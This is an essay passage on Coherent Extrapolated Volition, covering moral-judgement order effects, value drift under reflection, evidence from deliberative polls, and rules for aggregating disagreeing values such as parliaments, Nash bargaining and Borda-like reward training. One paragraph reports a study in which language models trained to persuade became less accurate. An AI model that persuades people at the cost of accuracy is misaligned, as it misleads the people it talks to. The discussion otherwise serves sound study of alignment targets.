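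Experts don't seem to correct for the order in which they see cases. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman published an experiment with more than 300 professional philosophers and a larger number of other people. Some questions described a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one case you can save them by switching the trolley to a track where it kills one person, and in another by pushing someone into its path. People who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly than people who see the switch first. The order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. The philosophers also apparently adapted their general principles to the case they saw first. The order influenced whether they later endorsed principles such as the idea that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

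In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they already had a stable opinion, were just as susceptible.

This is discouraging, but each philosopher saw the cases in only one order and couldn't compare their answers with those they would have given in a different order. An AI could show each simulated person both sets of answers. Based on the studies, intelligence and training are probably not enough to remove the effect, but the studies don't show what people would do after seeing it in their own judgments.

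Making someone's beliefs consistent can also change them more than necessary. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls experiments with a program that reasons about probabilities. He gave it a set of inconsistent beliefs, and it repaired them by replacing one belief at a time with another that fitted the rest better. Sometimes the final set was very different from the original, even though a consistent set existed close to the original. He gives no figures, and a program's beliefs are much simpler than a person's values. Still, people who fix their contradictions as they notice them may also end up further from where they started than they need to, even if each change makes sense. Goertzel's alternative to CEV is to look directly for a consistent set close to people's present beliefs and goals.

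Goertzel also changes Yudkowsky's example about Fred. Suppose Fred wants to marry Susie, supposedly because she is smart and sexy but really because she reminds him of his mother. An improved Fred would be disgusted by his earlier wish, so under extrapolation he might count as not really wanting to marry her. Goertzel expects many possible future Freds, some of whom would marry Susie. The AI could average them, but there are several kinds of average, so whether the wedding was part of Fred's volition might depend on a technical setting.

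### Advisors who have lived every life

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel found a related problem in theories that define a person's good as what a fully informed version of them would want. To compare two lives properly, the informed self has to know what each is like from the inside. Yudkowsky set a similar requirement in the discussion of *The Meaning of Right*, where a commenter asked whether a father who intends to have his daughter's genitals cut would change his mind after extrapolation. Yudkowsky answered that the father should at least know the different lives his daughter might lead as fully as if he had lived them himself.

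Sobel doubts that anyone could know many lives in this way. An Amish woman's experience of her life may depend partly on not knowing what the rest of society offers. Someone who had already spent forty years as a city lawyer could live on the same farm and say the same prayers without learning what they are like for her. If the advisor lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how the advisor experiences the later ones, so order matters here too.

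The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel thinks this might drive the advisor mad. Even if it didn't, the advisor would remember both loving the farm and finding it stifling, and would need some standard from outside those lives to choose between the two reactions.

These objections are serious for anyone who defines a person's good as whatever the advisor would choose. They are less serious for CEV, which, as crazy88 argued, can tolerate some error because it is a method and not a definition. The AI could model a few hundred versions of the Amish woman, each with a different selection of experience, and see what they have in common. They would probably all want her to be healthy. They might well disagree about whether she should leave the farm, in which case the AI would have no coherent wish to act on.

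### Seven versions of Armstrong

Even if someone's reflection always led to the same values, they might not want to end up with those values. Armstrong describes how this could happen to him, using successive versions of himself. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 sees no good reason to rank humans above other sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define, so he extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 isn't sure whether viruses are alive, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. Armstrong 6 sees beauty in everything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 is horrified that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to wipe out all life and preserve what is left in a world where nothing changes.

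Each version of Armstrong made the next for reasons he found good, but Armstrong 1 rejects Armstrong 7. He doesn't think the last version's values count for more because they developed from his own. He says he could probably be tortured into accepting any values, and that wouldn't make them his.

Yudkowsky replied with a story. A programmer shows the sequence to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work, and the AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. A commenter called cousin_it continued the story. The programmer admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks to be made a little smarter, so the AI asks for the general rule that determines which upgrades are safe. People would need better judgment to choose a safe way of improving it.

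Readers disagreed about which step should be forbidden. One blamed the first, because "more altruistic" can mean many different things. Another blamed only the last, since the others at least had reasons behind them. A third picked Armstrong 5, whose plan to value all worthwhile things is circular, and expected a more intelligent Armstrong to notice. Several steps also wrongly assume that a blurred boundary means there is no real difference between the two sides, and someone who "thought faster" and better would probably avoid that mistake. But Armstrong meant the chain only as an illustration, and better reasoning could lead just as far from where he started.

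The same kind of drift could end in tribal values. A man might want to be a better friend, then a more loyal neighbour. Because he admires loyalty, he comes to despise people who lack it, and then to distrust outsiders, who owe his town nothing. He might approve of every step, but his original self might still be ashamed of the result.

### Whether the present person should have a veto

One remedy is to let Armstrong 1 reject any later version that he objects to. One commenter compared this to an eighteenth-century white man who rejects rights for black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The man is right about where the reasoning leads, and a veto would protect his prejudice. Another commenter noted that a deeply racist person would never accept a non-racist version of his own values. As a compromise, he suggested letting the extrapolation go only two or three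 steps beyond what the person would accept now, and further only if the later version approves.

Others would have the first and last versions debate, and follow the last only if it persuades the first. But a much more intelligent version might persuade by something close to hypnosis. The builders could forbid anything either side would call manipulation, though the two might disagree about what counts.

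In the earlier discussion, a commenter said that even if a computer proved that hearing every argument would make him devote his life to cleaning outhouses, he would not defer to the version of himself who had heard them: "He's not in charge, I am." Children might have the same natural reaction to the adults they will become. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and who treat growing up as a problem to solve.

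A person's disgust at the end point of extrapolation is weak evidence against it if they have heard only the conclusion, but stronger evidence if they still object after someone has honestly explained every step. Yudkowsky's measure of distance roughly accounts for this difference.

Connie Rosati raised a deeper difficulty in 1995, the year after Sobel's paper. How people experience a life depends on their temperament and abilities as well as on what they know. To appreciate every possible life, the advisor would need traits the real person lacks. A timid man's advisor, for example, would need to love risk. As the advisor acquires more of these traits, it becomes less clear why the timid man should care what he says. Railton asks what the informed self would want for the uninformed one, but this may not solve the problem. An advisor who has come to love danger may recommend mountaineering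 to a man who would hate it, or pity him for the quiet life he enjoys.

Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" is a partial answer, because it lets the person choose the direction of change. If the timid man wishes he were braver, he has some reason to listen to a braver advisor. If he doesn't, the extrapolation shouldn't make him braver.

### Reasons to expect agreement

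Different people might still reach the same values. Yudkowsky's main reason for hope in *The Meaning of Right* is that nearly all humans have the same basic kind of mind. In his example, three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, and each is bound to think of giving everyone a third. He admits that a psychopath might insist on the whole pie and never be argued out of it, so he limits his hope to the "neurologically intact". Making an exception for a few unusual brains is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous if the builders start to treat disagreement itself as a sign of damage.

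Michael Smith argued in 1994 that having a reason to do something means that all fully rational people would want it done in your circumstances. If they would not agree, there are no such reasons. He was encouraged by the history of slavery, over which people once disagreed violently until argument helped bring most of them to agree. Derek Parfit argued in 2011 that nearly everyone would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought supporters of three rival moral theories were approaching the same conclusions by different routes. He accepted that deep disagreement under those conditions would give him much less reason to believe in moral truths at all.

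The history of slavery only partly supports Smith. Wars, laws and economic change did much to end slavery, and the slaves had never needed an argument to oppose it. Parfit's condition about distorting influences is also hard to apply. If anyone who still disagrees must be under a distorting influence, no disagreement could count as evidence against Parfit's view.

Sharon Street thinks the agreement that Smith and Parfit expect isn't guaranteed. On her view, a value can be mistaken only by the standards of the person's other values. She considers an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and whose other values all fit with this. Learning more facts and reasoning better would only make him more effective at torturing them. She gives the same defense of a man in one of Parfit's examples who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday.

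Neither character is much like a real person, and Street can explain why. Humans evolved under similar pressures and mostly grew up among other people. So her argument removes the guarantee of agreement, but it doesn't make disagreement likely. CEV can work without that guarantee if most existing people's values overlap enough, even if a few people are like Caligula.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raises a more worrying possibility, that human morality has two stable end points. At one, people want the typical person to have as many years of good life as possible. At the other, they want the typical member of their own group to have as large a lead as possible over everyone else. The commenter thinks most societies in history have behaved as if they wanted the second.

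Someone replied that those societies really wanted their own members to do well. Leaders appealed to this by pointing out how much worse off some other group was, because it is easier to put a group ahead of outsiders than to improve its members' lives. The same person expected extrapolation to end favouritism, because everyone would learn everyone else's life story, and we tend to care about people whose stories we know. That is plausible for strangers, but people in civil wars have sometimes killed neighbours whose life stories they knew well.

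### Small differences and very powerful AI

Even people who agreed on nearly everything after reflection might want very different futures. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. An AI with almost the right values, but no dislike of boredom, might fill the universe with one excellent experience repeated forever. Two slightly different sets of values produce similar rankings of ordinary options. But a very powerful AI chooses from a vastly larger range and takes the most extreme option, and the two rankings of extreme options can be almost unrelated.

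Yudkowsky uses this argument against AIs, but Carlsmith observes that nothing in it is specific to them. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repeated bliss, or with life in a machine that simulated a pleasant world, and by Yudkowsky's standards either would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. Even two people who wanted bliss might have slightly different ideas of perfect happiness.

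Failed predictions correct false beliefs. Yudkowsky has argued that nothing similar corrects an AI's values, so reflection could lead it to almost any values. Carlsmith asks why that wouldn't also be true of humans. People's values start closer to one another's than to an AI's, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to converge. He calls the belief that they would "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended".

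How much a difference in values matters depends on the kind of difference. Suppose Beth can divide 100 units of resources between pleasure (*p*) and friendship (*f*), and she values the result at *p*^0.6 × *f*^0.4, so a world that lacks either one is worth nothing to her. Carl has the same values with the exponents swapped. Dan cares only about pleasure. Each designs an ideal world, and Beth rates all three.

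| Whose ideal world | Pleasure | Friendship | Value to Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth's | 60 | 40 | 51 |
| Carl's | 40 | 60 | 47 |
| Dan's | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Beth would lose very little by living in Carl's world, but Dan's world would be a disaster for her. In everyday life she might not have noticed how different Dan was, since friends are one of his main sources of pleasure. Although its numbers are invented, the example suggests that people can safely differ about how much each thing matters if nobody leaves out something that others find essential. A future arranged around the most popular entertainment could easily be like Dan's world.

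Carlsmith thinks a great many people would make a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that humans are as dangerous to one another as an AI with alien values would be. He also shows that, taken to its limit, the argument implies you couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself tomorrow, since a book or a bout of indigestion might have changed your values slightly.

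CEV doesn't put any one person in charge, so Beth has some protection from Dan. She would object very strongly to a world without friendship, so the AI would not build it. But if people's ideal worlds diverged like this, the AI would have little guidance about what to build instead.

### Doubts about any final agreement

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that humanity had a single end point. He argued that a prediction about people is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and that there may be no collective volition that fits them all. He didn't expect even a very powerful AI to narrow the range enough, given that physicists haven't settled the laws of physics. He also objected to talk of a "final" state for humanity, because history so far has been a process with no end in sight.

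Yudkowsky would probably call this a case of large spread and tell the AI to wait. Hibbard objects that the AI would then wait for ever, and the proposal would have no effect on the future. That objection seems too strong, because nearly all of the possible futures could contain people who don't want to die in a plague, even if they have nothing else in common.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind question the idea that rational people who talked for long enough in ideal conditions would end up with one ethics. They call this the "axiom of rational convergence" in their 2025 paper, which rejects a single set of human values. They think people's values largely come from the conventions and institutions around them, so reflection has no fixed set of values to uncover. People inside a culture also find it hard to tell which rules are local and which exist everywhere, because breaking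 either kind brings punishment. Programmers looking for what all of humanity would agree on might therefore mistake the customs of their own circle for universal values.

If Leibo and colleagues are right, extrapolating people as if they "had grown up farther together" could still produce agreement, because simulated people who lived together for centuries might develop shared conventions. But they would agree through assimilation, as immigrants' grandchildren come to agree with their neighbours. Most of the conventions would probably come from the largest or most confident culture, and observers could easily mistake that culture's success for the discovery of what everyone had wanted all along.

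Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, also writing in 2025, doubt that most people will come to believe in the right values and be motivated to act on them. They warn against taking comfort from how much people agree today, because much of that agreement is about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health, peace and prosperity. A missionary and a hedonist, for example, both want a working hospital. Once technology has given them all such things, they will have to decide what to use them for, and they may find that they never agreed about that.

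### What happens when people deliberate

Nobody can run the reflection that CEV requires, but researchers have brought people together to learn about an issue and discuss it. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues invited more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. The voters received balanced briefing papers, talked in small mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. Republicans and Democrats also came to like each other more.

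These are big changes for a few days, and the one on immigration suggests that some hostile-looking policies have shallow support. But such events don't usually make people's views much more alike. Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 21 of these deliberative polls, comparing opinions before and after for 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. Views within the groups became only very slightly more similar.

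People's conclusions also depend on whom they reflect with. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a liberal city, talked only to one another, as did people from conservative Colorado Springs. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another, even in their anonymous opinions. An observer who saw only one city would have thought that discussion was producing convergence, when it was pushing the two cities apart. An AI that let people reflect only within their own nation or religion might make the same mistake.

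More recent experiments use AI as a mediator. The best-known, published in 2024 by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had 5,734 participants in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The successful statements followed the majority view but incorporated the minority's criticisms.

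This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to find common ground. It is weaker evidence that people's values converged, because two people can accept the same carefully worded statement for different reasons. For example, a Catholic and a socialist might both sign a statement about helping poor families and still disagree about what a family is.

AI can also persuade people without helping them reflect. In a 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. The models persuaded mainly by supplying large amounts of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Wei Dai's superintelligence with a perfectly crafted argument is still hypothetical, but participants in these conversations already relied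 on a model to select the arguments they heard.

### From a weekend to a thousand years

All of these experiments lasted hours or days, while CEV might extrapolate people over decades or longer. People who move eight points closer together in an hour might keep converging until they agree, stop there, or drift apart again over the next ten years as they hear new arguments. The failure of the 21 polls to make people more alike is also inconclusive, because a weekend may be far too short for arguments to affect people's basic values.

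The participants also had only ordinary mental abilities. They learned some facts about health care or immigration but very little about why they believed what they did, and they couldn't compare their conclusions with those they would have reached in another group. Most of them knew they would soon return to the same jobs, friends and news, which gave them a reason not to change too much.

The topics were mostly policies. When a Republican stops wanting to deport people, his values may have changed, or he may have learned that deportation would cost more than he thought. Only a change in values would be strong evidence about whether different values converge. The organisers also wrote the briefing papers, chose the experts and required participants to be polite to one another. These arrangements are sensible, but they depend on the organisers' view of what good reflection is.

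Researchers could get better evidence by repeating one discussion with many similar groups, changing the order of the arguments and the mix of people each time. Some conclusions would probably appear in almost every group, while others would depend on who spoke first. These experiments wouldn't reproduce a thousand years of thought, but they could identify opinions that change with the order of the arguments, which are poor candidates for what humanity would want in the end.

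## Combining extrapolated values when people still disagree

If people still disagree after reflection, the AI needs a rule for turning many extrapolated wishes into one course of action. The choice of rule matters most to small groups. Some rules let a majority do whatever it likes to them, while others let a small group block what everyone else wants until its demands are met.

### Strength of feeling, and the easier "no"

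Under Yudkowsky's coherence rule, a firm wish held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a muddled wish held by 60 percent, but he gives no formula for weighing them. If the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their wish, the 10 percent would have to care more than six times as much as the 60 percent. If it also halved the weight of the majority's wish for being muddled, the 10 percent would have to care more than three times as much.

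Yudkowsky uses cheesecake to illustrate why stopping something should take less agreement than starting it. Suppose our very distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason for the AI to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

These rules protect a minority from a plan that would hurt it badly and that the majority barely cares about. They do less for a minority with mild wishes, and they could help fanatics. Coherence increases when people support their wishes with stronger emotions or "more settled philosophy", and fanatics often have both. A ban on somebody else's religion or marriage also prevents something, so it might need less agreement than a positive plan. The tolerant majority's mild objections would count against the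 ban, but Yudkowsky doesn't say which side would win.

Yudkowsky loosened these rules because they force people to compromise. He was happy with compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, because a requirement to compromise will almost never be removed if removing it also takes compromise. He therefore thought a large enough majority might need the power to rewrite the initial procedure entirely. This would keep the programmers' mistakes from becoming permanent, but it would also let such a majority remove a minority's protection.

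### Acting only when nearly everyone agrees

The AI could instead act only on wishes that, say, at least 95 percent of people share. An 80 percent majority could then not impose its wishes on the other 20 percent, but a group of 3 percent would still have no protection.

The usual objection is that people might agree on very little beyond better health, longer lives, tastier food and a house for everyone. Even that would be an enormous improvement for most people now alive, so the objection is weaker than it sounds. Wishes that only a few people have are a more serious worry. If a language has 500 speakers, hardly anyone else cares whether the AI saves it. The AI would let the language die under a rule that requires active agreement, but would save it under a rule that requires only the absence of objections.

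According to Arbital, the AI can still act when people don't fully agree. For example, if two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for a kind they both like. If there is none, you should look for a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. This is sensible for juice, but few people would want a coin toss to decide between two religions.

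### A parliament of delegates

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more elaborate rule for a person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote. Someone who gives egoism 90 percent and utilitarianism 10 percent would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction. The utilitarian delegates win this concession by giving way on everything they care about less. Arbital applies the model to CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories.

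In an ordinary parliament, a bloc with 51 percent of the votes would not need to bargain. Bostrom proposes that the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this.

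*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) illustrates the bargaining through the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. The other sixty strongly oppose it, because they care about animals or think eating pork is forbidden. Ten of those sixty also strongly oppose the linguine with clams. No delegate strongly opposes the lentil curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it, even though many delegates would have preferred something else.

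This gives every minority some bargaining power, which it can use on whatever matters most to it. A minority that cares intensely about everything has little to trade, though. A majority can also prevail over the rest if it wants something badly enough. Arbital considers a case in which 90 percent of people would get so much out of ruling as "God-Emperors" over artificial people that no minority could offer them enough to give it up.

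The pretend lottery is also harder to arrange for people than for theories. Newberry and Ord say we can stipulate the delegates' ignorance because the parliament is imaginary. But CEV's delegates would represent people who "knew more", and it is strange to give them every relevant fact except how their votes will be counted.

### One percent who want everyone else punished

In 2023 Thomas Cederborg described a much worse problem in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely believe, and aren't just claiming as a bargaining tactic, that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. All the delegates think that each vote for this punishment gives it some chance of happening, so the heretics' delegates will give up a great deal to get the fanatics' delegates to vote for something else. They would even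 accept a milder punishment that was certain to happen. That punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky restates the problem with simple numbers. One percent of people would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else, and the other 99 percent would create a future worth +1. If a random person became dictator, the 99 percent could expect:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

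To them, a future worth nothing is slightly better than this, so they would accept a bargain that lets the fanatics use all the world's resources as they please in return for not hurting anyone.

If hell is *h* times as bad as the good future is good, the fanatics can do this once they make up more than 1/(1 + *h*) of the population. That is just under 1 percent if *h* is 100, and about one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, if *h* is a million. A tiny hostile group could take everything even if extrapolation had worked perfectly and left everyone else kind. Extrapolation might cure most such fanatics, but in a population of eight billion it would have to cure almost all of them to prevent this.

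The parliamentary version of CEV had been public since 2016. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg proposes limiting which preferences count. The AI would consider a preference about Steve only if that preference showed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The heretics would not approve of the AI considering the fanatics' wish, so the threat would disappear. Cederborg thinks any AI that acts for a group needs some such protection, because otherwise each person has almost no influence over the AI's goals that concern them.

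The rule seems right for the fanatics, but it would be hard to apply elsewhere. A wish to live in a world without Steve's religion may or may not count as a wish about Steve. An inquisitor who tortures heretics to save their souls would say he cares deeply about their well-being. If Steve is violent, he won't approve of the AI considering his neighbours' wish to have him locked up, so the AI could consider it only by treating it as a wish about their own safety.

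### Where the bargaining starts

Another remedy is to keep the bargaining but change the disagreement point, which is what happens if bargaining fails. It matters because nobody will accept a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal, and because those with little to gain from a deal can hold out for more. Besides a random dictator, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider using the worst available outcome for each party or "doing nothing" as the disagreement point.

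They then apply a rule named after the mathematician John Nash. For two parties, it chooses the outcome that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂

where *u* is the value of the outcome to each party, *d* is what that party would get without a deal, and *p* is its share of the total weight. The rule favours compromises. In one of their examples, one party values three options at 1, 0.7 and 0, the other values them at 0, 0.7 and 1, and both get 0 without a deal. The rule chooses the middle option unless one party has more than 70 percent of the weight.

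The rule's result for Yudkowsky's numbers depends heavily on the starting point. Assume the fanatics care only about punishing heretics, so that hell is worth 1 to them and everything else 0. The two sides can agree on any chance of hell.

| What happens without a deal | Chance of hell in the deal | Expected value to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A random person decides | 1 in 100 | −0.01 |
| Each side gets its worst outcome | 1 in 100 | −0.01 |
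| Nothing, worth 0 to both sides | 1 in 10,100 | 0.99 |

If the bargaining starts from nothing, the 99 percent keep almost all the value. But the fanatics still get a small chance of the hell they want, because the Nash rule gives every party with any weight some gain if it can. A designer who finds even that chance unacceptable has to exclude some wishes from the bargaining, as Cederborg proposes.

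"Doing nothing" can also favor some people over others. If it means that life goes on as it does now, people who are already rich and safe can demand a lot because they have little to gain from a deal, while people who are starving would agree to almost anything.

### Giving more weight to the powerful

One commenter on Arbital objected that equal weights would strip influence from researchers, investors and regulators, in effect proposing to start from people's present power. The commenter considers the reply that AI will make the world so rich that nobody has to lose. That reply works for people who only want happy, normal lives. An investor with 10,000 times the average person's wealth would still be richer with an equal share if the world's total wealth grew more than 10,000-fold. But he may also want to end animal farming everywhere or convert the world to his religion, and an equal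 share would cut his influence over such things by a factor of 10,000, however much total wealth grew. The commenter thinks these wishes almost inevitably conflict, because acting on any of them uses resources that somebody else wants for something else.

The commenter also asks what a well-meaning person should do if they became dictator of the world tomorrow. The dictator could divide everything equally or leave everything as it is, and people could justifiably object to either.

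Weighting people's values by their power may secure cooperation, but it would do little for minorities without money or influence. The result would reflect the values of people who run governments, companies and investment funds, and anyone who expected the rule would have a reason to increase their ability to cause trouble before it took effect. If the only aim is to prevent obstruction, it might be better to offer powerful people extra private wealth and keep equal weights for everything else. That would satisfy people who want wealth, but not those who want power to advance a cause.

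### Comparing how strongly people feel

Any rule that counts strength of feeling has to compare one person's feelings with another's. The gambles that Ana would accept can show how much more she wants one thing than another, but not whether her strongest wish is stronger than Ben's. An AI that could read brains might measure their emotions, but somebody would still have to decide whether equal emotion means equal importance, since a calm person with a lifelong conviction may care as much as an angry one.

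The AI could avoid the comparison by putting everyone on the same scale, with their best outcome at 1 and their worst at 0. But then a person whose worst outcome is mild boredom would have as much say as one whose worst outcome is torture.

Newberry and Ord mention a more refined method, which some philosophers favour for comparing moral theories. It scales each set of values so that all have the same variance, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) shows what can go wrong when an AI scales people's values this way and adds up the results. In its example, Bob gives one option the highest possible rating and every other option the lowest. His ratings barely vary, so the method stretches them enormously.

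With a million options, Bob's favourite is 1,000 points ahead of everything else. Someone whose ratings are spread evenly has only about 3.5 points between their best and worst options, so Bob could outvote 288 such people even if they all ranked his favourite last. With about 8 × 10²⁰ options he could outvote all of humanity, and a superintelligence choosing between possible futures would have many more. The most single-minded person alive would get his way, even if his feelings were no stronger than anyone else's.

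A parliament doesn't need such a comparison, because everyone has the same number of votes and decides how to spend them. Newberry and Ord think this stops a theory from gaining power merely by treating everything as extremely important, but Cederborg's fanatics get around that safeguard by making threats.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no voting rule can meet four reasonable conditions together if there are at least three options. The rule must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent collective ranking. It must rank one option above another if everyone does. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may always get their way.

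Newberry and Ord give the classic example of majority preferences that form a cycle. One third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so every option loses to another. Requiring a larger majority doesn't necessarily help. If ten people rank ten futures in the same circular order but each starts at a different point, 90 percent prefer each future to the next one, and 90 percent prefer the last to the first.

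Arrow's theorem doesn't prove that CEV is impossible, because it requires a collective ranking of every pair of options, and CEV can leave questions open. An AI that acted only on unanimous preferences would meet all of Arrow's other conditions, but then one psychopath could block anything. The alternatives are no more attractive. John Weymark proved in 1984 that if a rule may leave gaps but meets Arrow's conditions about consistency, unanimity and pairs of options, some group always gets its way when its members agree, and each member has a veto. If the group doesn't include everyone, the people outside it can't stop it.

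Arrow's rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. In a discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a commenter suggests that a theorem by John Harsanyi is more relevant. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that a group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values if the group and its members all choose consistently between gambles and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the AI would still have to compare how strongly different people feel. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless those measurements are comparable between people.

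An AI could often help people who have no consistent ranking. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could offer all three and let them choose, and it should certainly make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. Similarly, the ten people with ten futures might all want the AI to prevent an eleventh future.

### Goertzel's aggregated and blended values

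Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* replaces voting with a search for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that a short description is enough to specify it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually have.
- The evidence supports its beliefs.

Goertzel leaves many settings open, including how to weigh the criteria and what kind of average to use. He considers this a strength because different groups can use different settings. But the settings can decide what happens to a minority. In an invented example, 90 people think foreigners' welfare should count for 0 percent, and 10 think it should count for 100 percent. For each possible percentage, the AI raises its distance from each person's view to some power, then picks the percentage with the lowest average result.

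| Power | Weight given to foreigners |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| Very large | Nearly 50% |

The minority gets nothing at the first setting and almost half of what it wants at the last. A high power would also give ten bigots among 90 tolerant people just as much of what they want. Compactness could hurt minorities too, because a short description has little room for exceptions and local customs.

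Goertzel's method starts from what people want now, so he expects it to inherit more of humanity's "bad" aspects than CEV would. He suggests using the values people display in a reflective mood rather than in a rage. That might weaken some tribal values, but not the ones people hold calmly.

Readers often took "aggregated" to mean "averaged", so in 2012 Goertzel described a different version, coherent blended volition. As LessWrong summarises it, people would combine the most important parts of their different views into something new, and everyone would have to agree that the blend contained enough of their own contribution. People would do the blending themselves, using tools such as the internet, rather than leave it to an AI.

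Requiring unanimity would, in theory, protect minorities very well, because each person would have a veto. But among eight billion people, somebody will always refuse. If the organisers relaxed the rule, they would have to decide whose refusals to ignore. They would also probably hear mostly from people with the time, education and internet access to take part.

### How AI developers already combine disagreement

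Companies that train chatbots on human ratings face a small version of the same problem. They usually ask many people which of two replies is better, then fit a single score to each reply. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that when the raters disagree for reasons the system can't see, this method in effect uses a Borda count. In a Borda count, each person gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it.

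| Reply | Rank given by 60 people | Rank given by 40 people | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | Third | 120 |
| B | Second | First | 140 |
| C | Third | Second | 40 |

B wins even though 60 people prefer A. This is arguably fair, because B is everyone's first or second choice and A is the minority's last. But without C on the list, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. Adding C changes the winner, and C could be just a poor imitation of B. Whoever writes the list therefore has a good deal of power. If most of the replies, or most of the futures that an AI considers, are variations on one culture's ideas, the best of those ideas gets an advantage.

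Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that common training methods can fail to respect even a unanimous preference if the system has to score replies with a simple formula. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued the same year that developers should use the theory of voting and group decisions to choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers. At present, the training method often determines both without anyone having thought about them.

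Another approach is to allow several answers. In 2023, Sara Fish and colleagues used a language model to write a short list of statements that would represent a whole population's opinions. Their method aims to guarantee that if the list has five statements, any fifth of the population with sufficiently similar views gets one that represents it. In a trial with Americans, most participants felt well represented. Smaller groups have no such guarantee, and an AI can use the method only where different people can have different results.

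### Separate worlds

People who still disagree might not need to combine their values if they had enough space and resources. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving every person their own utopia, built by an AI that acts as their advocate. A few basic rules would apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using one utopia to attack another. Roko argues that most human conflict comes from living close together, and that people in very isolated places need little policing.

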